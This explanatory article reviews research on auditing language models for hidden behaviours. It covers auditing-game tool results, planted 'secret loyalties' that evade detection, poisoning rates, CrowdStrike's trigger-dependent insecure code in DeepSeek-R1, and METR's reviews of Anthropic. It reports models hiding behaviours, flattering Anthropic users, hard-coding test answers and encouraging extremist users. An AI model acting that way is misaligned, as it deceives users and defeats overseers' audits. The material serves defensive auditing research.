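| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

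None of the three best tools needs to read the model's internals. They resemble the test by Lucas and Havens and the first step of Microsoft's scanner, which also let a model write freely to see if it would reproduce its training data. This approach worked even on a behaviour with a trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour. When the model was made to write the user's messages, it repeatedly wrote as users from Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

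Tools that examine activations helped on the easier models, raising average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they hurt slightly more than they helped. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of this to agents failing to use the evidence they found. For a model that cheated on coding problems by writing in the expected answers, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming. This was the right clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents with the unassisted text-continuation tool didn't use it at all in two-thirds of their runs, and agents that made the suspect model more "honest" wasted time on faults it falsely confessed to.

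The way a model had been trained to have its hidden behaviour affected the investigator's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that were trained on documents describing their behaviour and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2 per cent on models that were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, and on these models no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who validated a tool only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well it works on the harder ones.

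A stronger investigator would probably do better than Haiku, but the scoring is generous, since a real auditor with one right guess and nine wrong ones would still have to work out which to believe. Many of the behaviours also show up constantly, so these averages are weak evidence about finding triggers that turn up once in a million prompts. With chat alone, for example, the investigator found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs.

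### Loyalty to a person instead of a trigger phrase

Most of the backdoors described so far respond to a particular string or date and always produce the same kind of output. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to favour a particular person or organisation, which Lamerton and Roger call the principal. It activates in a type of situation, such as when a user is considering something that would help the principal, and the model adapts its response to that situation.

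A broad loyalty defeats several of the methods for finding backdoors. Searching the vocabulary fails because there is no trigger phrase to find. Scanners that look for repeated output, as Microsoft's does for fixed payloads, fail because the wording changes each time. A single biased answer may be defensible, in which case the bias appears only when the auditor asks the same question about someone else. But a broad loyalty should surface more often in ordinary use than a random password does, and people can guess who the likely beneficiaries are.

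Lamerton and Roger tested a narrow loyalty to one politician, which activated only when a user held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The model then encouraged the user, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant. In new conversations that met the condition, the three main models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. They almost never showed it when the conversation concerned a different politician.

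In the audit, testers received different amounts of information and questioned the models in five ways, without access to their internals. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, method and amount of information. The table gives the best result from any method on any model.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
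| The situation that activates this loyalty, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| Whom it favours, but not the situation | 17% |

The zero detection rates cover 3,150 answers from seven trained models, too many for chance alone to explain, although the testers wrote only ten prompts for each method. The highest detection rate was five answers out of 30, when the testers asked one model directly about its loyalty to the named politician. On the three models trained mostly on harmless conversations, no method detected the loyalty in more than one answer out of 30, even with the politician's name.

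Petri, which plays out whole scenarios with the model being tested, also could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals until the testers supplied both the politician and the situation. Even then, the loyal version of the smallest model encouraged the user in 40 per cent of these audits, while the unmodified original did something similar in 70 per cent. An auditor without the original to compare against might have concluded that a clean model was disloyal to its users.

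Swapping the politician's name for others is a better check. With full information, the five questioning methods got loyal answers from the 7-billion-parameter model 18 per cent of the time for the real politician and 4 to 8 per cent for four others. This can confirm a suspicion, but searching for an unknown loyalty this way takes many conversations. With 200 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible situations and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations, and would first have to think of the right name and situation.

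### Looking at the training data

Auditors who could inspect the training data did much better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and rate how worrying each conversation was. The datasets were 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent poisoned. Of the conversations with the highest rating, five of seven, three of five and one of three, respectively, were poisoned. Any of those results would have led a careful developer to investigate.

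The method would work poorly if poisoned documents were much rarer. In each dataset, the monitor also gave its highest rating to two harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, roughly one document in 625,000 was poisoned, assuming all documents were about the same length. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor would flag about 13,000 harmless documents for every poisoned one it read.

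A loyalty may require more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, which would help the inspector. Under the same conditions, a fixed-trigger backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations and was still less reliable. But Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker could write training data that looks harmless, like the number sequences in the subliminal-learning experiments. They did not test probes or any other method that reads activations, and suggest that these might succeed where questioning failed.

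### Political terms and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders who find a conditional behaviour in a released model may still not learn how it got there, whereas in the auditing games somebody knows the right answer. The security company CrowdStrike reported one such behaviour in November 2025, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, to write code and added a few words about who the code was for. These words were irrelevant to the programming task and should not have affected the code's security.

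Without trigger words in the prompt, 19 per cent of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. The share rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms. Nearly three-quarters of the answers to the Tibet prompt were still free of serious flaws.

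CrowdStrike sent each model 30,250 prompts, or 250 for each of 121 combinations of added words. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, the 8.2-point increase for Tibet is about 2.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in about 3 per cent of comparisons, or three or four times among 120, so the Tibet result would be unconvincing on its own. CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong, which together are stronger evidence, but it does not report p-values or any correction for the number of comparisons.

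Another model graded the code, and its verdict on whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91 per cent of 85 sampled answers. Errors at that rate would affect the exact percentages, but would create a false difference only if the grader judged code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs.

None of this shows that DeepSeek intended the effect. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that the company trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to satisfy Chinese rules on political content taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that the association then spread to unrelated work. The wolf trait that came to depend on the word "Qwen" shows that a trigger can arise by accident. The small size of the effect doesn't rule out intent, since a saboteur might choose a small effect to avoid suspicion. To establish intent, an investigator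 would need the training data, internal records or a witness.

The model's refusals look more like the result of a policy. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so it could rule out a filter in DeepSeek's serving software, which a tester with only the company's app could not have done.

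CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek-R1's output on prompts with and without the political terms, so it needed no clean reference model. The method worked because the testers guessed the right subject, and CrowdStrike acknowledges that these biases were fairly easy to anticipate. If the model had instead been loyal to some obscure company, the testers would not have known which words to add.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

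For closed models, outsiders depend on what the company lets them examine. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It reviews Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no redactions.

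METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. But it based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

That doubt affects how much confidence a reassuring result should give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment returns "low risk" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but also 80 per cent of the time when it is high. Someone who began with even odds should be only 54 per cent confident that the risk is low after seeing that result. Any method that tends to return the same answer in both cases has this weakness.

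Access to the internal version changed METR's judgement on one point. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts separately from misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. It argues that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. It also claims a low risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, the category closest to a planted backdoor or secret loyalty. That claim takes up less than a page of a section more than 60 pages long.

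### What outside evaluators can see now

Evaluators gained considerably more access during 2026. In February and March, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The October review was published five days after the announcement but used the older, narrower terms.

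Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations. It argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and that they need to understand how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to be aligned. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

Evaluators may see evidence that the public cannot. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe the missing material in general terms. METR adds that much of the redacted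 evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outside readers cannot weigh.

An audit for hidden behaviour would face the same difficulty to a greater degree. Access to the training data helped most in Lamerton and Roger's tests, and the right to retrain the model helped most in the sandbagging game, but companies guard both closely. An auditor would also need to inspect the serving software to find something like the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. The auditor would then need some way to verify that customers receive answers from the system that was examined.

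Outside auditing is about to become more common in the United States. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement followed a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force, which The Jerusalem Post also reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to complete a board-level review of compliance by then.

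The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The list of deadlines also does not specify what they may examine. A company could meet the December date by hiring a firm that has only black-box access. With that level of access, Lamerton and Roger's testers found nothing until somebody told them whom the model favoured.
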